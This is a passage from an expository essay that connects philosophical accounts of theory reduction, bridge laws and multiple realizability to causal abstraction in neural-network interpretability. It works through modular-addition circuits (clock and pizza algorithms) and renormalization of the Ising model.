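| What it connects | Terms of two theories, such as "temperature" and "mean kinetic energy" | Values of variables in two models, such as a full set of velocities and 300 degrees |
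| One-to-one or many-to-one | Traditionally one-to-one, though some philosophers accept one-way links | Usually many-to-one |
| What it preserves | Laws | Effects of interventions |
| What justifies it | Evidence, including the success of the derivation | Construction by hand, or a fit to sampled interventions |
| Where it applies | Every system the two theories cover, such as all dilute gases | One system, with stated inputs and interventions |

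The difference between one-to-one and many-to-one is smaller than it looks. The map from molecules to temperature first averages the energies, which merges a huge number of molecular states, and then converts the average into degrees, which is one-to-one. Only the conversion needs a bridge law, because mean kinetic energy is already a mechanical quantity. We map the hand-built equality network in the same two steps, first checking whether h1 and h2 are equal and then calling the result Left.

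Philosophers also disagree about whether bridge laws have to be one-to-one. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues think the deduction needs only a one-way link, in which the high-level term applies whenever the low-level term does. Nagel mentioned such links in a footnote, and some readers concluded that he accepted them. Endicott, in *Reinforcing the Three 'R's*, replies that these readers left out the next sentence, where Nagel says that with one-way links the reduced science will not in general be deducible. An abstraction map is a one-way link, since it gives the temperature for any set of velocities but not the velocities for a temperature.

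One-way links matter most when many dissimilar low-level states correspond to one high-level state, which is the basis of the objection from multiple realizability. Nagel in effect ruled out bridge laws whose low-level side is a long list of dissimilar alternatives. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) rejects this restriction and agrees with the philosopher Elliott Sober that it is absurd to call a law inexplicable just because its derivation contains many "or"s. An abstraction map can be such a list, because the definition allows any function from low-level states to high-level ones.

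### Does an exact abstraction satisfy derivability?

If we know all of a network's weights, we can argue that exact abstraction meets both of Nagel's conditions. The map supplies the connections. To derive a high-level rule, we choose a combination of values for its input variables and find a low-level intervention that the map translates into that combination. We then run the network with that intervention and translate the result. By the consistency condition, any other suitable intervention would give the same answer, so one run determines the rule's output for that combination. Repeating this for every combination lets us derive the whole rule from the weights and the map.

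In the hand-built equality network, four runs, one for each combination of Left and Right, give the complete rule for Answer. To check that the choice of run makes no difference, we need to test all nine combinations of hidden values that inputs of 0 and 1 can produce.

The argument works, but it assumes more than experiments on trained networks usually provide. It requires an allowed intervention for every combination of values, and the condition must hold for all of them, not only for a sample. The trained equality network takes lists of continuous numbers as input, so no finite set of runs could cover every case. Its perfect IIA is therefore evidence that a derivation may exist, but it isn't a derivation. Also, if variables left out of the map affect the output, the derived rule holds only for the values they happened to have, which is why Méloux and colleagues recommend intervening on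 them as well.

Even a complete derivation of this kind explains less than the one for gases. The molecular derivation shows that the details don't matter because pressure depends on the molecules' speeds only through the average of their squares. A list of runs shows that the details don't matter for this network, but not why, or where else we should expect the same. Sober could fairly reply that the list still explains why the rule is true.

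A rule can also be derivable from a mechanism that doesn't compute it. Suppose two wires carry the numbers A and B unchanged from one end to the other. We translate the near end into the sum S, and the far end into "sounding" if its two numbers add up to 3 or more and "silent" otherwise. The alarm model from earlier is then an exact, constructive abstraction of the wires, and its rule follows from the way the wires work plus the map, even though only the map adds or compares anything.

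This is an extreme case of Needham's point. The alarm's rule reduces to the wires plus the map, and the map contributes nearly everything to the reduction. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) argues that bridge laws belong to neither of the theories they connect, and that the usual two-theory picture has no place for them. Causal abstraction at least treats the map as a separate component that we can inspect.

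Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues guard against a similar kind of cheating. As Tešić explains, they forbid auxiliary assumptions that imply the reduced theory by themselves or that use concepts foreign to the reducing theory. For networks, a good safeguard is to decide what the outputs mean before looking for a map. Experiments on trained networks normally do this, because the task already determines which output means yes.

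### Fitted maps and discovered identities

Someone could still object that scientists discovered the link between temperature and mean kinetic energy, whereas a trained rotation is chosen only because it makes the numbers agree. The philosopher C. Ulises Moulines made a similar complaint about accounts that define reduction as a mapping between mathematical structures. He wrote that without some relation between the things the two theories are about, we might have only "an ad hoc mathematical relationship" that fits by chance (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*).

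*The Justification Gap Problem for Theory Reduction* (Lorenzetti, 2024) extends the complaint to more recent accounts. One of them, by David Wallace, requires a map from low-level states to high-level states such that letting the system run and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and then running the high-level model. Causal abstraction's consistency condition is the same requirement with interventions in place of the passage of time, so Lorenzetti's question about what makes one such map a reduction and another an arbitrary match applies to causal abstraction too.

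Physicists fitted the temperature bridge law too, so fitting cannot be the whole problem. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues, in a passage that Lorenzetti quotes, say that scientists start with both theories and look for a bridge law that lets them deduce the gas law, rather than starting with a bridge law they know to be correct. Nagel granted that nobody can test this bridge law independently.

The gas case is still much stronger because the bridge law has only one adjustable constant, and the same value works for helium, nitrogen and every other dilute gas. Thermometers also measured temperature long before anyone could estimate the energy of a molecule. By contrast, dividing the activations of 16 neurons into two sets of eight rotated coordinates leaves 64 angles to adjust. The result applies to one layer of one network, and a network with different weights needs a new search.

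Some network variables have a meaning apart from the map. Whether the left pair matches depends only on the input, so "these coordinates carry Left" is a factual claim that could turn out false, as a similar claim did for BERT. By contrast, we defined the alarm's S as A + B, so nobody could discover that S is not the sum. The map is then a convention, and the only factual claim is that the alarm depends on S alone. So whether a map is a convention or a hypothesis, in Nagel's terms, may depend on the variable.

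Neither kind of variable gives us a discovered identity by Kuipers's standard. Kuipers holds that an identity leaves nothing to explain. By this test, even the equation between temperature and mean kinetic energy is not basic, because he explains it by a simpler identity between being in thermal equilibrium and having equal mean kinetic energies. Likewise, when certain coordinates in a network carry Left, the weights that feed into them explain why. The experiments support the claim that these coordinates play the role of Left. Lorenzetti thinks this is all a reduction needs, because a quantity is whatever plays its role. This view is called functional reduction.

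### Derivations that run backwards

Van Riel lists some odd consequences of defining reduction as only derivation using bridge laws. One is that every theory reduces to itself, since it follows from itself. Similarly, every causal model is an abstraction of itself under the identity map, which is harmless as long as nobody treats it as a substantive result.

Every theory also reduces to any inconsistent theory, because a contradiction implies everything. The causal models used here can't be inconsistent, since running one always gives each variable exactly one value. The closest counterpart to an inconsistent theory is an empty list of interventions, which makes any model count as an abstraction of any other.

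For gases, the most important oddity is that derivations can run in both directions. Kuipers observes that we can start with the gas law, use the bridge law to replace T with E, and derive pV = (2/3)nE. The molecular equation then reduces to the gas law just as well as the gas law reduces to it. Kuipers avoids this by using only the simpler identity about thermal equilibrium. This identity and the molecular equation together imply that pV has one fixed value for each thermal state, the same for equal amounts of any gas. That is enough to define a temperature scale and derive the gas law. The gas law and the identity, however, imply only that pV depends on E, not that it equals (2/3)nE. They can still support the molecular equation, because they imply that if one gas obeys it, all gases do.

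When the map between two descriptions is one-to-one, each is an abstraction of the other, as when we describe a network's activations in original and rotated coordinates. When the map merges states, as in the alarm example, abstraction holds in only one direction, at least between finite models when the map has to reach every high-level state. The map from molecules to temperature also merges states, but the standard derivation of the gas law is reversible because it starts from the mean energy, after averaging has already removed the molecular detail.

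So abstraction is often asymmetric in cases where derivation is symmetric. But this asymmetry reflects only a loss of detail. It doesn't make the low-level model more fundamental, just as a daily budget isn't more fundamental than the monthly budget that abstracts from it.

Nagel recognized that a reduction needs more than derivation to be interesting, and van Riel points out that critics often overlook his further conditions. The premises should be well established, and the reducing theory should rest on a wider range of evidence than the reduced one. It should also unify laws that had seemed unconnected, and extend or correct the theory it reduces. The kinetic theory of gases does well on these conditions. A circuit that describes one network has well-established premises, since we know the weights, but it unifies very little.

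### Corrected laws and images

Nagel's demand for correction is hard to reconcile with strict deduction, because true premises can't imply a false law, and many of the laws scientists want to reduce are slightly false. Real gases obey the ideal gas law only approximately. According to Kepler's laws, planets move in ellipses, but Needham, following the physicist Pierre Duhem, notes that Newton's theory contradicts these laws because the planets also attract one another.

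Kenneth Schaffner's 1967 solution is to derive a corrected law strongly analogous to the original. Endicott describes one of Schaffner's examples. Until the late 1950s, biologists typically defined a gene as at once the smallest piece of a chromosome that could mutate, the smallest piece that could recombine with its partner, and the section responsible for a trait. These turned out to be different stretches of DNA, so molecular biology implies a corrected genetics rather than the one Mendel proposed.

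The hand-built equality network needs a correction of the same kind when its inputs can be any numbers, because it gives the wrong answer for two mismatches of very different sizes. The circuit's rule follows from the weights only if this exception is added. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues, as Tešić reports their view, require a corrected theory to share the essential terms of the original and to fit the evidence at least as well. The corrected rule fits better, but it is doubtful that it shares the circuit's terms, because it depends on the size of each mismatch and the circuit's gates record only whether there is one.

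Schaffner later described a continuum from strong analogy, where we keep the old theory's entities, to weak analogy, where we replace them, as chemists replaced phlogiston with oxygen. We face the same choice with approximate abstractions. With only two rotated coordinates per relation, the equality network's first layer came close to a perfect IIA, which is a good reason to keep Left and Right in our account of that layer. The third layer stayed near chance, so we have no reason to look for them there. The definition of approximate abstraction doesn't include a cutoff between such scores.

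Clifford Hooker, Paul and Patricia Churchland and John Bickle developed Schaffner's idea into the new-wave model. They construct the corrected theory, or "image", entirely in the vocabulary of the reducing theory, deduce it from that theory, and then compare it with the old theory. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) reports Hooker's claim that the deduction needs no bridge laws, since it uses only lower-level terms. For the gas, the image is pV = (2/3)nE. It has the same form as pV = nkT, so we can find the link between E and T after the deduction by comparing the two equations.

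The philosopher Peter Fazekas replied that the new-wave model still needs bridge laws, because they guide the deduction and let us recognize its result as an image of the old theory. Mechanics implies endlessly many equations about molecules. Only someone who already connects E with temperature, at least tentatively, has a reason to pick out this one as the image of the gas law.

Interchange interventions support Fazekas's side. The experimenter has to choose which activations to copy when the algorithm's Left changes, and that choice is already a rough bridge law. This is true even though the interventions resemble a new-wave method, in that the experimenter copies activations without first translating them into high-level values. Endicott further objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the new-wave model repeats Nagel's when the image closely matches the old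 theory, and that the result is replacement rather than reduction when it doesn't.

Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues conclude that Nagel was right about reduction, and that the difficulties raised against his account either disappear on inspection or are open philosophical questions that don't refute it. In their version, the generalized Nagel–Schaffner model, one first uses auxiliary assumptions to derive a special case of the reducing theory, such as pV = (2/3)nE. One then substitutes terms using bridge laws and checks that the result is strongly analogous to the original law. Reduction in this model mainly aims to show that the two theories are consistent and to let evidence for either one support the other. Tešić finds faults in how they assign probabilities to bridge laws, but shows that evidence for either theory can still support the other in a modified version of the model.

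We don't need evidence for the low-level theory of a neural network, because we can read the weights. If the algorithm correctly predicts the effects of new interventions, that success can make us more confident in the map, which we couldn't read off from the network, but no more certain of the weights.

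## Modular addition: one algorithm realized in many ways

Needing a new map for every network matters less if researchers keep finding the same algorithm. They have studied this most closely with modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, the answer is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Most experiments use a prime modulus, such as 53 or 59. The network receives two numbers, scores every possible answer, and outputs the one with the highest score.

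### Adding with sines and cosines

Small networks learn to place the numbers on a circle. If the modulus is 7, neighboring numbers are 360/7, or about 51, degrees apart. If w is this angle, the number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn ends where it started, sums that differ by a multiple of 7 land on the same point.

For example, 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. The angle for 5 is 257 degrees and the angle for 4 is 206 degrees. Together they make 463 degrees, a full turn plus 103 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network has only the coordinates of the two points, but it can multiply them to get the coordinates of the new point:

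cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Each possible answer c then gets the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. In the example, the score is 1.00 for c = 2, 0.62 for 1 and 3, −0.22 for 0 and 4, and −0.90 for 5 and 6.

With a modulus of 59, the runners-up would score 0.994, so a little noise could change the answer. Networks therefore use several circles. On a circle with frequency k, every number sits at k times its usual angle, so different numbers become neighbors. If the modulus is 7, the runners-up to 2 are 1 and 3 on the circle with frequency 1, but 5 and 6 on the circle with frequency 2. Adding the scores for frequencies 1, 2 and 3 gives the correct answer a total of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

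### Clocks and pizzas

Neel Nanda and colleagues discovered this method in a trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called it the clock algorithm and reported that a slightly different transformer used another algorithm. Both of their transformers added modulo 59. Attention is the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different inputs. One transformer had ordinary attention, which can multiply, and the other had constant attention, which could only add the two points.

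The second algorithm, the pizza, works with the midpoint between the two points. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 231 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 463 degrees, the position of 2 again. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the center, so the network only has to find the nearest line, which is like finding the right slice of a pizza. This step needs absolute values rather than products, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily.

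The pizza algorithm multiplies each score by the midpoint's distance from the center, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it scores the correct answer poorly when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the center. The numbers 6 and 3 also add up to 2, but their midpoint is only 0.22 from the center, so 2 gets a score of just 0.22. Other circles make up for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another, as 6 and 3 are on the circle with frequency 2.

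| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| How similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two input points | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance, from 0 (the correct answer's score depends only on how far apart the inputs are) to 1 (the distance makes no difference) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The first two rows fit the formulas. The pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint, so moving either input has the same effect, and the score depends on the distance between the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75 percent. They also found that some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and that varying the network's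 width and attention strength produced abrupt switches between the two algorithms.

### A template for both

These results seemed to refute the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar inner workings. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify any number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because 7 × 13 = 91. For example, the numbers with a first remainder of 3 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those with a second remainder of 10 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

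A network can narrow down the answer in a similar way when the modulus is prime and can't be split into factors. When the modulus is 7 and the answer is 2, the circle with frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3. Frequency 2 gives positive scores to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 gets a positive score from all three. McCracken and colleagues call these sets of numbers approximate cosets. They prove, for a simplified model of the network, that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score clearly highest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 89 their estimate is about 4.5, close to the number trained networks used.

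They tested the idea on transformers of both types and on plain networks without attention, with one to four layers and moduli up to several thousand. In the first layer, almost every neuron's input was close to a sine wave in one number plus a sine wave in the other. Replacing the neurons with these fitted waves left accuracy at 100 percent over a wide range of training settings, although the deeper layers of transformers needed additional terms. Plain networks with a single layer and no learned embedding (the table that turns each number into a point) use every possible frequency, or 29 frequencies for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or an embedding reduces this to a handful, and the difference remains unexplained.

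Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and deny that clocks occur in practice. They reexamined Zhong and colleagues' published networks, analyzing all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency together. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, two directions captured more than 99 percent of the variation, and the points formed the same disc of midpoints. The exception was a plain network that received the two points side by side instead of added together. Its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, but the disc is a flattened projection of that torus.

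This shows that the two transformers begin in the same way, but the differences in the table remain. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on how much an algorithm has to specify. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Their template leaves open which frequencies a network uses, how many, and how it combines them. A causal model has to specify its variables, so the template is a family of causal models rather than one.

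If we removed detail until only the two inputs and the answer remained, the resulting model would fit every network that adds correctly, whatever happens inside it. The template is more informative because some systems that add correctly don't fit it. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the days of the week.

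### Many states and many networks

Newer work has described the common pattern more precisely and found more variety within it. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a plain network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one of the 11 possible frequencies. A single neuron's scores are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the network adds up all the neurons. In an idealized version, the correct answer scores 10.5, the two numbers that are double an input score 4.75, and the other wrong answers score −1. For 5 + 4, this means 9 scores highest, with 8 and 10 tied for second.

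He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU function after training, without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with absolute values or squares, but fell to 4 percent, about chance, with a function that returns its input unchanged. Low-level models with different rules can therefore implement the same algorithm. The weights can also vary widely. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if each neuron follows a suitable sine pattern with a random starting angle, the network becomes more likely to add correctly as it gets wider. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a network that had to look up the values of variables before adding them also developed a neuron that closely matched the known circuit.

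In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three transformers to add modulo 53 and looked for the smallest part of the activations that each needed for the task. In all three, adding 1 to an input rotated this part, but the frequencies of the rotations differed between networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, calls agreement on algorithms weak universality and agreement on internal representations strong universality. Schiffman's results support only weak universality.

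These results are about many networks that share one algorithm. Within a single network, many activation states also correspond to one value of a high-level variable. For example, seven pairs of inputs sum to 2 modulo 7. An ideal clock maps all seven pairs to the same point, while an ideal pizza maps them to four midpoints, at distances of 0.22, 0.62, 0.90 and 1.00 from the center. The abstraction map translates all four midpoints into "the sum is 2".

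A network can also hold several copies of one value. When Schiffman continued training with a penalty on large weights, the relevant part of the activations grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the network came to use nearly all of its 26 possible frequencies. A few dimensions were still enough to do the task, but the network failed only when many more were removed. This complicates interchange interventions, because if an experimenter swaps one copy of the sum, the others still carry the old value and may keep the answer from changing. The swapped dimensions may therefore carry information about the sum even when interchange intervention accuracy is low.

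### Does multiple realizability block reduction?

A high-level state is multiply realizable if different low-level states or systems can produce it. Hilary Putnam in 1967 and Jerry Fodor in 1974 used this as an argument against reduction. Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, explains the argument with the law that smoking causes lung cancer. To reduce this law, we would use bridge laws to translate "smoking" and "lung cancer" into lower-level terms. But different cigarettes may contain different carcinogens, so the chemical counterpart of "smoking" is a list of alternatives that may have nothing chemically in common, and no single chemical law is equivalent to the original. Putnam and Fodor accepted that each instance of smoking is some chemical event, but denied that smoking as a type corresponds to a chemical type.

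Putnam also argued that the higher-level explanation is better. A rigid square peg 15/16 of an inch wide fits through a square hole 1 inch wide, but not through a round hole 1 inch across, because its diagonal is about 1.33 inches. This holds whatever the peg is made of. A reductionist could respond by listing every possible microscopic structure of such a peg, and the list would apply to exactly the same pegs. Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, replies that the list would still include chemical bonds and the angles between them, which are irrelevant to whether the peg fits. They would be just as irrelevant if pegs could have only one microscopic structure, so the case for the geometric explanation doesn't depend on multiple realizability.

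Sober replied to Putnam and Fodor that physics can explain every individual event that a higher-level science explains, even if the explanation includes more detail than we want. Ross answers that Putnam and Fodor's argument concerns types of event. For example, the weights of one network explain why it answered 2 when given 5 and 4, but not why many networks with different weights all need more than one circle.

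Jaegwon Kim, building on David Lewis, replied to Putnam and Fodor with functional reduction. In this approach, we define a high-level property by what it does, find the low-level states that do it, and explain how they do it. Classical genetics, for example, defines genes by their role in passing on traits, and molecular biology finds DNA sequences that play this role and explains how they work. The sequences needn't all be alike. When the low-level states differ between groups, Kim and Lewis reduce the property separately for each group, which is called local reduction. Pain in humans then reduces to one neural state and pain in octopuses to another.

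Kim accepted that a property with such varied realizers is unfit to appear in scientific laws. In *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, Esfeld, Sachse and Soom object that a reduction should explain how one theory can be right about physically different things. They propose dividing a functional type into functional sub-types, each of which matches one type of physical realizer. A sub-type is defined entirely in the higher-level theory's terms, unlike "pain in octopuses". This should be possible because realizers of different physical types have different effects, and the higher-level theory should be able to describe some of those differences.

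Kim's functional reduction works well inside a single network. The role of "the sum is 2" is to make 2 the highest-scoring answer. Four midpoints play that role in the ideal pizza algorithm, and the network's rules explain how. There is no reason to eliminate the sum as a genuine property, since the midpoints are related. They all lie on one line, just as many arrangements of molecular speeds share one mean energy.

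Rellihan argues in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* that a property defined by its effects isn't distinct enough from them to cause them. If "the sum is 2" only meant "whatever makes the network answer 2", saying that the sum caused the answer would be empty. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because the experimenter identifies the activations by the inputs that produce them, and only then finds out how they affect the output.

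When we compare networks, each map from activations to sums is a local reduction, because it applies to only one network. The small networks still have something in common below the level of the algorithm, since their neurons follow the same sine patterns. Kim's view would suggest that "the sum" is merely a label we attach to unrelated states, which would be plausible if the networks had nothing in common at that lower level.

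Functional sub-types suit these networks better. A network that relies on frequency 1 and one that relies on frequency 2 rank different answers just below the top one, and a network that uses the pizza algorithm gives lower scores when its two inputs are far apart. We can describe both differences in terms of numbers and scores, without mentioning neurons. Zhong and colleagues' distance measure is in effect a test for a functional sub-type.

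Some low-level differences have no such counterpart. If we reorder a network's neurons along with their weights, every score stays the same. Kim argued that we have no clear reason to count two realizers as different unless they differ significantly in what they cause. By that standard, many apparent cases of multiple realizability are one realizer in different coordinates. In another of Schiffman's experiments, three transformers learned to predict the same random process. The parts of their activations that mattered were nearly perpendicular to one another, yet after a suitable change of coordinates their correlation was about 0.99.

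The small networks are therefore rather weak evidence for multiple realizability, at least of the kind Putnam and Fodor had in mind. Llama's base-10 addition is a better example because it shares the small networks' task but not, as far as we know, their algorithm. Kim's suggestion that we need a separate answer for each kind of system is much more convincing if we ask what "adding modulo p" is in Llama as well as in the small networks.

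### From exact abstraction to conditional irrelevance

Multiple realizability doesn't by itself make a high-level explanation autonomous. In a passage that Rellihan quotes, Woodward calls conditional irrelevance "much stronger than multiple realizability". Multiple realizability requires only that some different low-level states share a high-level value, while conditional irrelevance requires that such states not differ in their effects.

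Exact causal abstraction implies conditional irrelevance. Suppose i and j are two low-level interventions with the same high-level translation, so that ω(i) = ω(j). By the consistency condition,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)) = Run(H, ω(j)) = τ(Run(L, j))

The two interventions therefore have the same effect on every high-level variable, even if they differ in other ways. In the ideal pizza, for example, we can replace the midpoint of any run with the midpoint from 5 + 4 or from 6 + 3. Both replacements translate into "set the sum to 2", and the network answers 2 in both cases.

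The converse nearly holds. If interventions that translate to the same high-level intervention always have the same high-level effect, we can list the effect of each high-level intervention in a table. Causal abstraction also requires the proposed high-level model to produce this table.

The same derivation works for two networks. If the same high-level model is an exact abstraction of both, interventions on the two networks have the same high-level effect whenever they translate to the same high-level intervention. It then makes no difference which network we intervene on, just as it makes no difference which midpoint carries the sum. Two networks that merely share a template may not fit the same causal model, in which case this does not hold.

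The derivation applies only to interventions that meet the consistency condition. Geiger and colleagues note that, for interchange interventions, this means only values that occur on actual inputs. In practice the range is often narrower. *Arithmetic in the Wild* defines causal abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, requires the two models to agree only on their outputs. A perfect result by these definitions shows that the remaining details are irrelevant to the output for the swaps in the dataset.

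The details are irrelevant only to effects that the high-level model contains, as with the alarm whose loudness depended on A. The midpoints from 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 lead to the same answer, but the first gives it a score of 0.90 and the second a score of 0.22. A high-level model that included the score would need another variable for the distance between the inputs.

For an approximate abstraction, the conclusion weakens in proportion to the error. If the high-level model is never off by more than 0.1, two interventions with the same translation can differ in their effects by at most 0.2. An average error of 0.1 doesn't guarantee this bound for any particular pair, because the error on a few interventions can be much larger.

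Total cholesterol is multiply realizable, but how it divides between LDL and HDL still matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of heart disease is 2 × LDL − HDL. A total of 200 could consist of 150 LDL and 50 HDL, which gives a risk of 250, or of 100 LDL and 100 HDL, which gives a risk of 100. Setting LDL and HDL to either pair of values translates into "set the total to 200", so the consistency condition fails, as it did for the two diets. The total still counts as a cause by Woodward's minimal criterion, because some ways of changing it change the risk. But an explanation in terms of the total isn't autonomous, because we also have to know how the total divides.

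We could make the abstraction exact by allowing only interventions that keep LDL at three times HDL. The risk is then always 1.25 times the total, so lowering the total from 200 to 160 lowers the risk from 250 to 200. This model would work for a diet that changes both kinds of cholesterol in proportion. But if a drug lowered the total to 160 by reducing only LDL, from 150 to 110, the risk would fall to 170, and the model would still predict 200.

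## The Ising model: coarse-graining and renormalization

An exact abstraction guarantees that low-level details make no further difference to the high-level outcome, but it doesn't explain why they don't. Physicists address that question with a set of methods called renormalization, which they usually introduce with the Ising model, a simplified picture of a magnet. It consists of spins, tiny magnets that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighboring spins tend to line up, and heat disrupts this alignment.

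In the one-dimensional version, the spins s1, s2, s3 and so on form a chain. Each pair of neighbors contributes a factor of e^K if the two spins agree and e^(−K) if they disagree. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to its weight, which is the product of these factors. The coupling K is the strength of the pull between neighbors divided by the temperature, so cooling the magnet raises K. When K is 1, neighbors are e² (about 7.4) times as likely to agree as to disagree, so they agree 88 percent of the time.

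### Summing out every second spin

Suppose we care only about the odd-numbered spins. We can remove each even-numbered spin by adding up the weights for its two values, which physicists call decimation. s2 affects the weight only through its bonds with s1 and s3, so we can sum over each even spin separately (textbook *From Qubit to Qubit*, 2026).

Let K be 1. If s1 and s3 are both up, s2 contributes e² = 7.39 when it is up and e^(−2) = 0.14 when it is down, which makes 7.52. If s1 and s3 differ, s2 agrees with one and disagrees with the other whichever way it points, so it contributes 1 + 1 = 2. With s2 gone, agreement between s1 and s3 therefore counts 3.76 times as much as disagreement. A direct coupling K' between them would give a ratio of e^(2K'), so K' has to be 0.66. The general rule is

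tanh K' = (tanh K)²

In a chain with free ends, tanh K (the hyperbolic tangent of K) is the chance that two neighbors agree minus the chance that they disagree. When K is 1, this is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The rule gives the corresponding difference for spins two places apart, 0.76² = 0.58. Decimation doesn't change the surviving odd spins, so the correlation between them stays the same, as *Introduction to renormalization* points out. The probability of each arrangement of these spins also stays the same.

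The result is another Ising chain, so we can repeat the step.

| Spins kept | Coupling between neighbors | How often neighbors agree |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 88% |
| Every 2nd | 0.66 | 79% |
| Every 4th | 0.35 | 67% |
| Every 8th | 0.11 | 56% |
| Every 16th | 0.01 | 51% |

Some details disappear completely. Suppose the couplings in another chain alternate between 1 and 2. Summing out an even spin gives tanh K' = tanh 1 × tanh 2, so K' is 0.94 throughout. A chain whose couplings are all 1.28 also gives 0.94. After one step, we can't tell from the odd spins which chain we started with.

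### Flow, fixed points and universality

A renormalization step consists of coarse-graining followed by rescaling, which here means calling the new distance between neighbors 1. The old and new chains then differ only in their coupling, which flows through the values 1, 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 as we look at the magnet from farther away.

A fixed point is a coupling that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and another at infinite K, where they are all aligned. Repeating the step moves every other coupling toward 0, which is why a one-dimensional magnet doesn't stay magnetized at any temperature above absolute zero.

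Physicists call a small departure from a fixed point relevant if it grows with each step and irrelevant if it shrinks. Near the fixed point where all spins agree, a little disagreement is relevant, because if neighbors disagree 1 percent of the time, spins two places apart disagree about 2 percent of the time, and spins four places apart about 4 percent. Near the fixed point at K = 0, a weak coupling is irrelevant, because a correlation of 0.1 between neighbors becomes 0.01 after one step and 0.0001 after two.

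A two-dimensional grid of spins has a third fixed point between order and disorder. Couplings above a critical value of about 0.44 flow toward order, and those below it flow toward disorder. At the critical value, the grid contains patches of every size in which the spins are aligned. To reach this state, an experimenter has to adjust the relevant parameters, which are the temperature and the external magnetic field. Irrelevant parameters don't need adjusting, because their effects fade at large scales.

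This explains universality, the fact that very different materials behave alike near their critical points. As certain magnets warm toward their critical temperature, their magnetization shrinks in proportion to the remaining temperature difference raised to a power of about 0.33. The density difference between a liquid and its vapor vanishes with the same power. The powers match because both systems flow toward the same fixed point, and the differences between them are irrelevant, meaning that they shrink under repeated coarse-graining.

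Decimation is much more complicated in two dimensions. Each spin in a square grid has four neighbors, and summing out the spin gives one weight if all four neighbors agree, another if three agree, and a third if they split evenly. Couplings between pairs can't reproduce all three weights, so a new coupling among the four neighbors appears. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, note that the exact result links spins over long distances. Physicists can drop the unwanted couplings, but the coarse model is then only approximate.

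### From probabilities to causes

Decimation is almost a causal abstraction. The abstraction map drops the even spins and keeps the odd ones. If we hold s1 up, s3 is up 79 percent of the time in both the original chain and the decimated one. The two chains also agree when we fix any other combination of odd spins. But holding s2 up has no equivalent in the decimated chain, because it makes s1 and s3 each point up 88 percent of the time, independently of each other, and no setting of the odd spins does that. We have to exclude this intervention, like the one that fixed voter 3's vote.

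But the Ising model only assigns probabilities to arrangements, and those probabilities don't determine what happens when someone forces a spin to point up. Suppose a coin toss sets s1, and each later spin copies the one to its left with probability 0.88 and otherwise points the opposite way. This causal model gives every arrangement the same probability as the Ising chain with K = 1. Forcing s3 up has no effect on s1, because each spin affects only the spins to its right. If each spin copied the one to its right instead, the probabilities would be the same, but forcing s3 up would make s1 point up 79 percent of the time.

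To choose between such models, we need a rule for how the spins change over time, called a dynamics. Méloux and colleagues use the Metropolis rule in their benchmark. The computer picks a spin and flips it if that gives a more probable configuration. Otherwise, it flips the spin occasionally, at a rate chosen so that the long-run frequencies match the Ising probabilities. If we hold s1 up and keep updating the other spins, they settle into the Ising model's frequencies for cases in which s1 is up. Under this rule, influence runs both ways along the chain, and decimation correctly predicts the long-run effects of holding any surviving spin.

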